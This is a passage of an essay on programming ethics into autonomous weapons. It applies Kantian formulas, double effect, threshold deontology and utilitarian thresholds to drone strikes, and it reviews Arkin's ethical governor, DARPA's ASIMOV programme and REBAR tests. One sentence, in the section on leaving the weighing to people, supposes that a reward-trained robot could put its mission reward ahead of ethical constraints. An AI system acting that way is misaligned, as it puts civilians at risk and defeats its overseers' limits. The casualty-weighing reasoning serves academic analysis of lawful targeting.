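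The last of these results is a fault in the program, not in Kant's formula, since the attacker uses the civilians to pressure the garrison. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their definition of a cause is simple. For instance, it cannot identify the cause of death when someone shoots a man already dying of poison. With a definition that allowed several deaths to count together as a cause, the program would forbid the market bombing.

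But it would not set a limit on side effects. Lindner and Bentzen's further principle, for what Kant called wide duties, such as helping others, might seem to set one. It requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. In their example, Bob must rescue a drowning woman instead of walking past, even though neither choice treats her merely as a means.

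This principle makes matters worse when applied to a strike. Suppose the strike on the mortar is certain to save the six soldiers and kill the three civilians next door. Under Reading 1, the programmer can make the strike permissible by describing its goal as the soldiers' survival. Firing then has six beneficiaries and holding fire has none, so the drone must fire. It would have to fire even if 300 civilians were in the house, because their deaths are not among the strike's goals. If a smaller missile would also save the six soldiers but kill only one civilian, the drone could choose either missile, whereas the law would require the smaller one.

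Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, to prevent as many people as possible from suffering harm through circumstances. If this included people harmed by the drone's own missile, it would favour the smaller missile and forbid killing 300 civilians to save six soldiers. But it would consider only the number of people harmed, so a broken finger would count as much as a death. Lindner and Bentzen also do not explain what to do if one action benefits the most people and another leaves the fewest harmed.

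### Attacks on civilians as a universal law

The universal-law formula does not require anyone to define what counts as a means, but its verdict on killing civilians depends on why the attacker wants to kill them. On the practical interpretation, a maxim fails if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted it.

Suppose a state's maxim is to bomb enemy civilians to keep its own civilians safe. The maxim fails because it would defeat its own purpose if every state at war followed it, since the enemy would bomb the first state's civilians. A maxim of bombing civilians to bring about a lasting peace also fails, if Kant was right that some methods destroy the trust that peace requires. *Kant's Spies* uses similar reasoning about espionage. If every nation used spies whenever it could not protect itself otherwise, no nation could rely on the others to settle disputes by law.

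But suppose the purpose is to reduce the number of workers in the enemy's factories. If both sides bombed civilians for this reason, both would achieve their purpose, so the maxim passes this part of the test. A maxim of killing civilians to wipe out a people the attacker hates also passes. A Kantian can reply that no state could rationally will a world in which others killed its citizens. But that is a contradiction in the will, which in Olson's logic produces only an imperfect duty to refrain sometimes.

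The usual purpose of bombing civilians is to make the enemy surrender. The maxim fails if bombing by both sides would make both populations more determined to resist, but passes if the side with more bombers would still win. A machine would therefore have to predict how societies behave in war, although the formula was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

The humanity formula is a better basis for discrimination because it does not depend on such forecasts. Whether the attacker wants safety, peace, fewer factory workers or a surrender, the plan works by killing civilians, and none of these purposes benefits the people it kills.

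### Civilians the drone does not aim at

Respect for persons gives a strong reason not to aim at civilians, but much less guidance about civilians who die when a drone aims at something else. Nagel argues that an absolute ban on causing innocent deaths would make no sense, because in some situations innocent people will die whatever anyone does. His ban therefore covers only what an attacker deliberately does to people. He accepts the doctrine of double effect's claim that an attacker may sometimes cause deaths as side effects, but he doubts that the doctrine always draws the line in the right place.

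Nagel considers an air attack on a village of 100 people, about 20 of whom are guerrillas. The army might describe its method as bombing the area where the guerrillas are, with the other 80 deaths as side effects. Nagel rejects this description because anyone who bombs the village slaughters the civilians in it. By contrast, a doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients does not kill the other. His argument is convincing for the village, where the attacker does not try to separate civilians from guerrillas. It is harder to apply to the lorry beside the market, where the drone is aiming at one vehicle but its missile also kills the people standing next to it.

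Proportionality requires a rule between Reading 2, which forbids such deaths, and Reading 1, which ignores them. Kantians and others who believe in individual rights have several ways of trying to provide one.

One is the idea of liability to defensive force. A person who poses an unjust threat may lose the right not to be attacked, to the extent necessary to stop the threat. This would repair the first result for the lorry. A programmer could change the formula so that the drone must treat everyone it uses as a means either as an end or as someone liable to attack:

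Permissible(*a*) ⇔ for every person *p*: Means(*p*) → (End(*p*) or Liable(*p*))

If the driver is liable, the drone may aim at him. The civilians in the market have done nothing to make themselves liable, so Reading 1 still permits any number of their deaths as side effects, and Reading 2 still permits none.

Liability also fits the law poorly. A soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has arguably done nothing to lose his rights, yet the law allows the invaders to attack him. In *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles*, McMahan argues that some principles in Michael Walzer's theory of just war cannot come from individual rights and sometimes permit violating those rights. He adds that such principles may still be reasonable as practical compromises. A programmer could therefore mark every enemy combatant as liable because the law allows attacks on them, but that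 label would not follow from Kant's theory.

A second reply is that an attacker has a duty to take care. Walzer argued that soldiers must avoid aiming at civilians and must also try to reduce the danger to them, even at some risk to themselves. This duty should be more demanding for a drone, which has no crew to protect. It can fly lower to get a better view, or wait longer, and the only risks are that the aircraft is lost or the target escapes.

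The duty gives some practical meaning to treating bystanders as ends. Engineers could test for this by running the drone's program on the same scene with and without the people in the market. If the drone chooses the same missile, moment and angle of attack both times, even when a safer option would work as well, the bystanders have made no difference to its decision. But care only reduces the number of deaths, so if every precaution still leaves three civilians in danger, the drone needs another rule to decide whether destroying the lorry is worth three lives.

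In *Failures of Just War Theory*, Kamm approaches unintended deaths by asking how inviolable different groups of people are relative to each other. This could help decide, for example, whether an army should expose its own soldiers to more danger to spare enemy civilians. But ranking the groups does not determine how many deaths a given military advantage can justify.

### Constraints with a threshold

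A third reply is threshold deontology, the view that a deontic constraint holds until the cost of keeping it becomes high enough. For example, a doctor must not reveal a patient's secrets to spare someone embarrassment, but may have to reveal one to stop an epidemic. Applied to side effects, the rule might be that a strike is permissible only if it is expected to save at least *T* lives for every civilian it is expected to kill:

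*G* ≥ *T* × *C*

*G* and *C* are again the expected lives saved and civilian deaths. For the original strike on the mortar, *G* is 4.8 and *C* is 3. If *T* is 5, *G* would have to be at least 15 for the drone to fire, so it holds fire. If *T* were 1.5, *G* would have to be only 4.5, so the drone could fire.

This is the formula for a utilitarian casualty limit, *C* ≤ *k* × *G*, with *k* equal to 1/*T*. A Kantian can therefore measure proportionality in the same form as a utilitarian, but the reason for the number differs. A threshold above 1 reflects the view that killing a bystander is worse than failing to save someone. That view is plausible, but neither it nor the humanity formula gives a reason to choose 5 over 3 or 20. The casualty formula also works only when the military advantage can be expressed as lives saved.

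Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary, since it would be odd if a strike that saved 15 people were permissible and one that saved 14 were a grave wrong. A defender can answer that many reasonable rules have this problem. A country needs a voting age, for example, even though nobody becomes fit to vote overnight. This is a fair defence of choosing some number, provided that people choose it openly and before the drone flies.

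The same threshold should not apply to deliberate attacks on civilians. If it did, the drone could bomb a market whenever doing so would save five times as many people as it killed, and there would be no separate rule of discrimination. A threshold deontologist can set a much higher threshold for deliberately killing civilians, perhaps thousands of lives for one, while an absolutist forbids it however many lives it would save. Nagel explains that absolutism requires people to avoid committing murder no matter what, but not to prevent it no matter what. An absolutist drone would therefore not bomb one market even if that were the only way to stop the enemy from bombing ten.

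Nagel defends only a qualified absolutism. He thinks people should keep to the restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Even then, when it may be impossible to keep to them, breaking them does not become "all right", so someone may face a choice in which every option is wrong. Under ordinary threshold deontology, by contrast, breaking a restriction is justified once the reasons for doing so are weighty enough.

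A program that can only return "permitted" or "forbidden" cannot represent Nagel's view. It would need a third answer for cases where both attacking and holding fire are wrong, and a person would have to decide what to do and take responsibility for it. A drone is unlikely to meet the condition of extreme certainty, since even with a small error rate, most of the exceptions it identified would be mistakes. Its designers could therefore exclude deliberate attacks on civilians from its options and use a threshold only for side effects.

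## Combining prohibitions with the weighing of harm

A drone that must never aim at civilians, but may sometimes kill them as a side effect, needs both a prohibition and a way to weigh harm. The doctrine of double effect combines the two in one test, which permits a person to cause harm as a proportionate side effect of doing something good, even if causing the same harm as an end or a means would be wrong.

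### The conditions of double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs. Later writers turned this into four conditions, and an action must satisfy all of them:

1. The action itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
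2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Firing at the ammunition lorry satisfies the first condition if the lorry is a military objective and the missile is a lawful weapon. It satisfies the second if the attacker wants to destroy the ammunition, but not if he also hopes that deaths in the market will frighten the town. It satisfies the third because the missile would destroy the lorry even if the market were empty. The attacker must then decide whether destroying the lorry is worth the bystanders' lives. Bombing the market to make a garrison surrender fails the third condition, so it is prohibited however many lives it might save.

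The standard illustration is a pair of bombers who are certain to kill the same number of civilians. One wants the deaths because they will weaken the enemy's resolve, while the other is aiming at a military target and foresees them. The doctrine condemns only the first, and an act utilitarian objects that the civilians die in both cases. A defender can answer that the bombers would behave differently if the civilians fled before the raid. The second bomber's plan would still work, whereas the first would have to pursue them.

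Critics who agree that intentions matter raise the problem of closeness. The man who bombs the market could claim that he intends only to flatten it while people are inside, and that their deaths are a side effect he regrets. To address this, the philosopher Warren Quinn revises the doctrine to consider whether the attacker deliberately involves people in his plan in a way that harms them. The market bomber does, because his plan requires people to be there. Quinn does not forbid such harm absolutely, but he requires a larger benefit to justify it.

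Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. If a designer trained a machine on officers' judgments about which deaths in past strikes were intended, those judgments might partly reflect whether the officers approved of the strikes.

### Walzer's demand that attackers accept risk

Michael Walzer thought the four conditions were too easy to meet. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, explains that a soldier could apparently satisfy the rule on intentions by concentrating on the military target and then doing what he had planned anyway. Walzer adds a second intention, a duty to reduce the danger to civilians even at some risk to the attacker. This closes the loophole because it requires action. His example is Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where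 Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although any Germans could have come out shooting.

The extra demand can change which attack is permissible. During the Second World War, British and Norwegian officials wanted to destroy the Vemork plant in occupied Norway, which made heavy water for German atomic research. They sent commandos because bombing was more likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded in 1943 without casualties. Production later resumed under tighter security, and American aircraft bombed the plant, killing 22 Norwegian civilians. Walzer thinks the original doctrine would have allowed bombing from the start, while his version required the commandos to try first. He does not ask soldiers to take risks that would almost certainly ruin the operation or cause losses too heavy for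 it to be repeated.

Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israel's armed forces, reject part of this. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, so a state should put his safety ahead of that of foreign civilians outside its control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit reply with a case in which Hezbollah has seized an Israeli kibbutz. They argue that the soldiers who retake it should accept the same risks whether the people trapped inside are Israelis, foreign visitors or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought as human shields. Luban sides with Walzer and notes that the law of war does not divide civilians by nationality. But the law does not define which precautions are "feasible" or how much risk a soldier must take.

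A drone has no crew on board to protect, but the same dispute arises if it is defending troops on the ground. If it circles for ten minutes so that a family can leave the house next to a mortar, the mortar's crew has ten more minutes to fire at those troops.

### A program that checks for double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the conditions in a logic that can express what an agent knows, believes and intends. Their program first checks that no rule forbids the action. It then checks that the net benefit is above a threshold γ:

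Σ (value of what the action brings about − value of what it ends) > γ

The sum covers every moment from the action up to a chosen time horizon. The agent must also intend at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. A further condition, that the agent would prefer not to be in the situation at all, was too hard to formalise and was left for later.

To test whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the first effect. If the second effect then no longer happens, the first was a means to it. For example, if someone throws a stone at a window, deleting the stone leaves the window unbroken, so the throw was the means of breaking it.

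Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested this on two trolley cases, in which a trolley is heading for two people. Each death counts as −1, and γ is 0.5. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. If the program deletes that person, the other two still survive, so that death is a side effect and the switch is permissible. In the second case, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a man in front of it. If the program deletes the man, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means and the push is impermissible. The calculations took only a few seconds.

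Like Lindner and Bentzen's program, the deletion test is sensitive to wording. Suppose a programmer records a death in the market as "the bystander is dead". The program deletes the bystander, the missile still destroys the lorry, and the death counts as a side effect. If the programmer instead writes "the missile killed the bystander", the program deletes the missile too, so the lorry survives and the same death counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object.

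The program also checks bad effects one at a time, so it has the same fault as Lindner and Bentzen's Reading 1. If the bomb on the market kills more people than the surrender required, none of the deaths counts as a means. The condition on intentions could still block this attack, but only if the program has a record that the attacker intends the deaths.

That record is hard to obtain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with double effect, but the two behave identically, so an inspector who can see only their inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. The inspector could ask each system what it intends, but would have to trust the answer. In the trolley tests, the programmers gave the agent an obligation to save the two people,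 and the program derived its intention from that. A drone's intention could similarly be derived from its orders. The intention would then be easy to inspect, but only as accurate as the orders.

The benefit condition is a weak rule of proportionality because it uses a difference instead of a ratio. With γ at 0.5, an attacker could kill 1,000 bystanders to save 1,001 soldiers. The program also cannot handle uncertainty, so it cannot represent a missile with an 80 per cent chance of hitting a mortar. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) later sketched an algorithm to help automate proofs in the same logic.

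### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan had already built a prototype for weapons by 2009. It came out of a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the project as giving a robot an artificial "conscience" based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire. Arkin hoped such robots might act more humanely than soldiers under stress.

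The governor sits between a drone's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor goes through four steps:

1. **Identification.** The drone's perception software classifies the target, for example as a combatant, and estimates how certain the classification is. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the governor blocks the attack. The drone can then try to get a better view.
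2. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks the attack against every active prohibition. Some come from the laws of war and stay in place from one mission to the next. Others belong to the current mission, such as a ban on firing outside a designated zone. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. **Obligation.** At least one rule must require the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, the drone holds fire and continues its mission.
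4. **Harm.** The governor looks for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target without violating a prohibition or causing too much damage.

The third step is unusual, since the law never obliges an attacker to fire merely because a target is lawful. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that permission alone does not justify lethal force. Before each mission, the operator must read and accept every obligation, so that a named person has taken responsibility for each kind of attack. The drone may never override a prohibition by itself, but a human may do so after a warning.

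In the fourth step, the governor estimates the "carnage" from each release position, including damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy combatants and friendly forces. The designers call this calculation utilitarian. It resembles act utilitarianism in counting enemy deaths, which the legal rule of proportionality leaves out, but it adds up only harms. The governor accounts for the value of destroying the target separately, as a level of military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table gives the most damage it may accept at each level.

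| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers made up these values to demonstrate the program. An army using such a table would have to decide where "low" ends and "medium" begins, and who sets the level of necessity. It would also need to add a limit to the last row, which permits "high" damage for a level 5 target whether that means 30 civilian deaths or 3,000.

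### The cemetery and the convoy

The team ran the governor in a simulator with a drone that carried missiles and 500-pound bombs. The control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so all restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside a zone where the drone may fire, and it has identified them with confidence. But the governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and it prohibits attacks on targets near such landmarks. The governor therefore blocks the attack at the second step, without estimating the harm.

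This prohibition is broader than the law it is based on. The law protects cultural property from attack, whereas the program forbids attacking any identified target close to such property. A tank parked beside a museum would be safe even from a weapon too small to damage the museum. The error protects civilians, but an enemy who discovered it could shield its tanks by parking them beside museums.

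In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The rule about hospitals forbids damaging one but not firing near one, so the convoy's position does not rule out an attack. The obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, and the governor searches for a position from which to release a bomb. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital because that is prohibited. It rejects positions that would damage the apartment building because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, and it allows the attack, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

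The two results show the appeal of putting prohibitions first. The governor would have blocked an attack on the cemetery whatever its military value, so it avoids the act utilitarian's problem of approving an attack on civilians whenever the forecast is favourable enough. In the taxi case, it also limits side effects, which the humanity formula could not do. The law follows the same order, applying discrimination before proportionality.

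### What the algorithm does not minimise

The governor's search can miss the least harmful attack, which is a serious flaw. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds the release position that causes the least harm with that weapon, and compares that harm with the table. It tries a less effective weapon only if the harm is unacceptable.

Suppose the target's necessity is level 3, so the table allows medium damage. The bomb would cause medium damage even from its best position, while a missile would cause none. The governor checks the bomb first and, because the damage is within the limit, selects it without checking the missile. An attacker who chose weapons this way could break the legal duty to minimise civilian harm when choosing weapons. The attacker would also fail Walzer's test, although the designers present the search as a way of applying it.

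The governor could discard every option whose chance of success is too low, then choose the least harmful of the rest. This would address a defender's possible objection that a weaker weapon is often no real alternative. In the designers' hypothetical figures, a bomb has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy, and a Hellfire missile has 20 per cent. If the drone fired all four of its missiles, and their chances of success were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. These differences are a good reason to consider effectiveness, but not to stop at the first acceptable weapon.

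The search also covers weapons, aiming and release positions, but not time. In the convoy scenario, the governor's options do not include waiting until the convoy has driven away from the taxi. Since an obligation to attack already applies, the drone fires as soon as it finds an acceptable option. Walzer's second intention would require it to wait if the convoy was unlikely to escape.

Both scenarios assume that the drone has identified its target correctly. The designers call this a major assumption and expect accurate identification to become achievable. The simulations therefore tested what the governor does with correct information, not how often it would mistake a line of buses for a convoy.

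### Leaving the weighing to people

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School took a different approach, which grew out of work on underwater robots. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a chart of goals. Each goal can end in success, permanent failure, or an imminent breach of an ethical constraint. The third outcome matters because a robot about to break a rule should often act differently from one whose engine has failed. For example, a drone sent to destroy a lorry might fly home if its missile jams, but follow the lorry if people gather around it.

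Before the mission, software checks that the vehicles can carry out their goals and recognise each constraint, and that no path through the chart breaks a constraint. The chart can also require the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force. Brutzman and colleagues prefer this approach to training a robot with rewards, because a robot trained that way might put the reward for completing its mission ahead of behaving ethically.

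Their robot does not weigh harm. They assume that the mission planners have already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. This avoids the governor's arbitrary table, but the planners still need another way to decide how many bystanders are too many. The proof also holds only if the robot can recognise when it is about to break a rule. If a programmer records that a drone can recognise civilians, the software treats this as true, even if the drone cannot recognise them at dusk.

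More recent work has returned to numerical weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) derives them automatically and applies them to a hypothetical autonomous weapon that must weigh the protection of its own forces against proportionality. As with the governor, the designers assume that the weapon's target recognition is reliable. Trading force protection against proportionality is also legally risky. Luban argues that protecting soldiers cannot have absolute weight, because an army could then use overwhelming firepower and call every civilian death collateral. A weapon that combines the two scores needs a separate limit to prevent this.

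### Testing machines for ethical readiness

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, awarded seven contracts for a programme called ASIMOV, which aims to measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* describes the main tool as software that generates many increasingly difficult ethical variations of a scenario. The programme runs for 24 months in two phases, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. The contractors include CoVar and, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales.

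In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues also propose a DARPA-funded scoring system for legal compliance, in which 0 means the planned use is illegal and 1 means it just meets the law. A letter after the number shows that the weapon does more than the law requires, and an A stands for Walzer's double intention. They plan to run many variations of the 2009 convoy scenario but do not yet report results. Their scale could make reducing civilian harm look optional, when Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimise it. The A would make more sense as a mark for accepting extra burdens to spare civilians.

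*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes another DARPA-funded team's tests of a simulated quadcopter that searched an area for military assets, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. The team ran it in 215 configurations, varying how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were present and how close they stood. It was good at telling civilians from enemy personnel and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets that had civilians nearby, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

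This supports Arkin's decision to make the governor a separate component. The quadcopter could recognise civilians but still marked targets beside them, so a designer has to add a rule that uses this information.

A commander who saw only a system's REBAR scores could think it had improved when it had done worse. The score for each run is the difficulty of the easiest test the system passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tests it passed. In the paper's example, a system passes tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest test, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67 per cent.

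The test of bystander safety also checks for a prohibition, not proportionality. A drone that never marks a target near civilians could pass the test, although the law sometimes permits an attack that endangers them. To test proportionality, the researchers would need scenarios in which some attacks near civilians are acceptable and others excessive, and they would have to decide which are which.

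## Deciding whom to attack when identification is uncertain

Arkin's ethical governor, like every other rule for discrimination, works only if the drone identifies its targets accurately. A ban on attacking civilians does not protect a farmer whom the drone has classified as a soldier.

To identify a target, the drone has to perceive what someone is doing, for example whether a man is carrying a rifle or a metal pipe. It also has to judge whether this makes him a lawful target. Better cameras reduce mistakes of perception, but even a perfect picture may not be enough to make that legal judgment.

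A drone has to recognise surrender to spare soldiers who surrender. A camera may show that a soldier has raised both hands, but not whether he is giving up or signalling to the men behind him. Wounds are just as hard to interpret. A soldier lying in a ditch may be unconscious or waiting in ambush. Blood on his sleeve does not establish that he is protected from attack, because a wounded man who is still firing is a lawful target.

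Civilians who take part in fighting are even harder to classify. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. An armed man walking towards an insurgent camp may belong to the group, or he may carry a gun because the area is lawless. Lawyers also disagree about when participation begins and ends, so even if a drone correctly detects that a man has buried a bomb, its designers could disagree about whether it may attack him on his way home.

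### Whether software can apply the word "civilian"

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that no robot could tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, because doing so requires an understanding of people's intentions. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argues that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language, but the programmer has to specify every element. The law does not supply such a specification of "civilian". The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey adds that robots lack adequate sensors and the common sense to interpret what the sensors detect.

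A programmer can use a negative definition by having software treat everyone as a civilian by default and look for evidence that a particular person is a combatant. This works well if the enemy wears uniforms. Otherwise, the programmer still has to specify what counts as evidence, and Sharkey's objection then applies to the definition of a combatant.

A classifier that learns from labelled pictures needs no written definition, but it also learns the labellers' mistakes. If officers labelled every man who dug beside a road at night as a bomber, the classifier would learn to do the same, and a test against the officers' labels would not reveal the mistake.

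Another reply is that critics demand too much. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that they misunderstand the legal rule, which forbids soldiers to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately, and that they ignore how armies develop and deploy these weapons. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* concedes that the rule cannot require machines to be perfect, because humans are not perfect either. Its publisher is the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey co-founded to campaign for a ban. The concession is right about isolated mistakes, but an army that knows its weapon often mistakes civilians for combatants cannot excuse each death as an accident.

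The evidence on error rates is better for objects than for people. Recognition is easiest when the target is a machine with a distinctive shape or signal and few civilians are nearby, as with a submarine in the open ocean. Sharkey's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. It only identifies the signal, so whoever chooses where to launch it has to judge whether an attack is acceptable.

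Sharkey expected that within fifty years machines would, at most, have a limited ability to tell combatants from civilians in narrow circumstances. That now looks too pessimistic about perception, given how well the simulated quadcopter in the REBAR tests told civilians from enemy personnel. But a simulator is more orderly than a war, and the conditions the team varied did not include surrender.

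Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, expect future weapons to distinguish combatants from civilians reliably, and favour using only weapons that can. They support this partly by noting that computerised weapons already hit targets more accurately than people do. But accurate aim does not protect a civilian whom the weapon has targeted by mistake.

### Why half of the people flagged can be civilians

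Combatants in a mostly civilian area are hard to identify reliably, as are the rare cases in which killing civilians would save lives. Suppose a drone watches a district of 2,000 people, 1 in 20 of whom is a combatant. Its classifier flags 95 per cent of the combatants and 5 per cent of the civilians.

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 1,805 | 1,810 |
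| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Half of the people the classifier flags as combatants are civilians, because civilians outnumber combatants 19 to 1. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 people correctly. A program that labelled everyone a civilian would classify the same number correctly.

The same classifier's flags would be correct much more often in a trench where half of the people are combatants. Of 2,000 people there, it would flag 950 combatants and 50 civilians, so 95 per cent of its flags would be correct. An error rate measured on a test range therefore does not establish how often the weapon's flags will be correct elsewhere. Its users also need to estimate the proportion of people there who are combatants, and that estimate may be little better than a guess.

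Checking with a second sensor can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's, it would flag about 90 of the combatants and 5 of the civilians among the 190 people. About 95 per cent of the people flagged twice would then be combatants. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a spade that looks like a rifle to one camera will probably look like a rifle to another.

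### The utilitarian threshold

A utilitarian machine can apply its expected-utility formula to an uncertain target. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a combatant, *B* the gain from a correct attack and *C* the loss from a mistaken one. If holding fire scores 0, the expected utility of attacking is:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is above 0 when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that the machine should attack when:

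*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *C* is nine times *B*, the threshold is 90 per cent. The drone should then spare everyone its classifier flags in the district, since each has only a 50 per cent chance of being a combatant. To reach 90 per cent while still finding 95 of the combatants, the classifier could flag at most 10 of the 1,900 civilians.

Anyone using the formula must state how bad a mistake is, but the formula sets no minimum level of certainty. Suppose each combatant would go on to kill three people unless stopped. An act utilitarian also counts the combatant's own death, so killing him saves two lives on balance, and killing a civilian by mistake loses one. *B* is 2, *C* is 1 and the threshold falls to a third. The drone should now attack all 190 people, killing 95 civilians along with the 95 combatants to save 285 others.

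A rule utilitarian can object that this leaves out the effects of such a policy. If half the people an army attacks are civilians, other civilians will have less reason to stay out of the fighting, because staying out does not protect them. Adding these effects to *C* raises the threshold, but only as far as the forecast supports.

The formula also assumes that the drone must attack now or lose the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor with three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

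Watching a suspect can be the right choice for the same reason. Suppose *B* is 1, *C* is 9 and a man has a 92 per cent chance of being a combatant. Attacking him scores 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20. If ten more minutes of observation would establish whether he is a combatant, but a combatant would have a 30 per cent chance of escaping in that time, watching scores 0.92 × 0.7, or about 0.64. A utilitarian drone should therefore wait, even though the probability that he is a combatant is above the threshold for attack.

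### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

A Kantian might prohibit intentionally killing a civilian, whatever the benefit. This rule is clear when the target's identity is certain, but Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of extending such prohibitions to uncertain cases causes problems. If any chance of killing a civilian rules out an attack, the drone can never fire, because there is always some chance. If the prohibition applies only when the target is certain to be a civilian, it will almost never apply. The natural compromise is to allow an attack only when the probability that the target is not a civilian exceeds some threshold, such as 95 per cent.

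Double effect does not avoid the choice. A drone that shoots a farmer by mistake has aimed at him, though someone might argue that his death is only a side effect because the intention was to kill a combatant. Huemer points out that a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government could use a similar excuse, saying that the plan would have worked just as well if everyone there had been a soldier. To reject the excuse, a defender of double effect has to say that it is wrong to aim at people whom the attacker has good reason to think innocent, and then specify how good the reason has to be.

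*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised a problem for any fixed level. In its example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Her moral theory permits her to kill a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids her to kill someone who endangers others unknowingly.

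Suppose she is 96 per cent certain that each skier is acting deliberately, and her theory requires 95 per cent certainty that she will not kill an innocent person. Each shot alone meets that requirement, but if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent. So she may shoot either skier but not both. A drone would face the same problem with two men digging beside different roads.

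One reply applies the limit to the whole series of attacks, so that she may not fire the second shot once she has fired the first. Huemer objects that this makes one person's treatment depend on unrelated cases. With a 5 per cent limit on the total risk, a drone that was 99 per cent certain of each target could attack five people but would have to spare the sixth, even though the evidence against him was just as good. Its designers would also have to decide whether to count attacks by other drones.

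In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney instead assesses each choice separately. The marksman may shoot both skiers because each shot is permissible on its own. Jackson and Smith anticipated this and imagined her killing both with one bullet. Tarsney answers that she still makes two choices if she could have shot either skier alone. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she makes one choice, and it is too risky. A drone with two small missiles would therefore be allowed to attack both diggers, while a drone with one large bomb would not, even if the risk to civilians was the same. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

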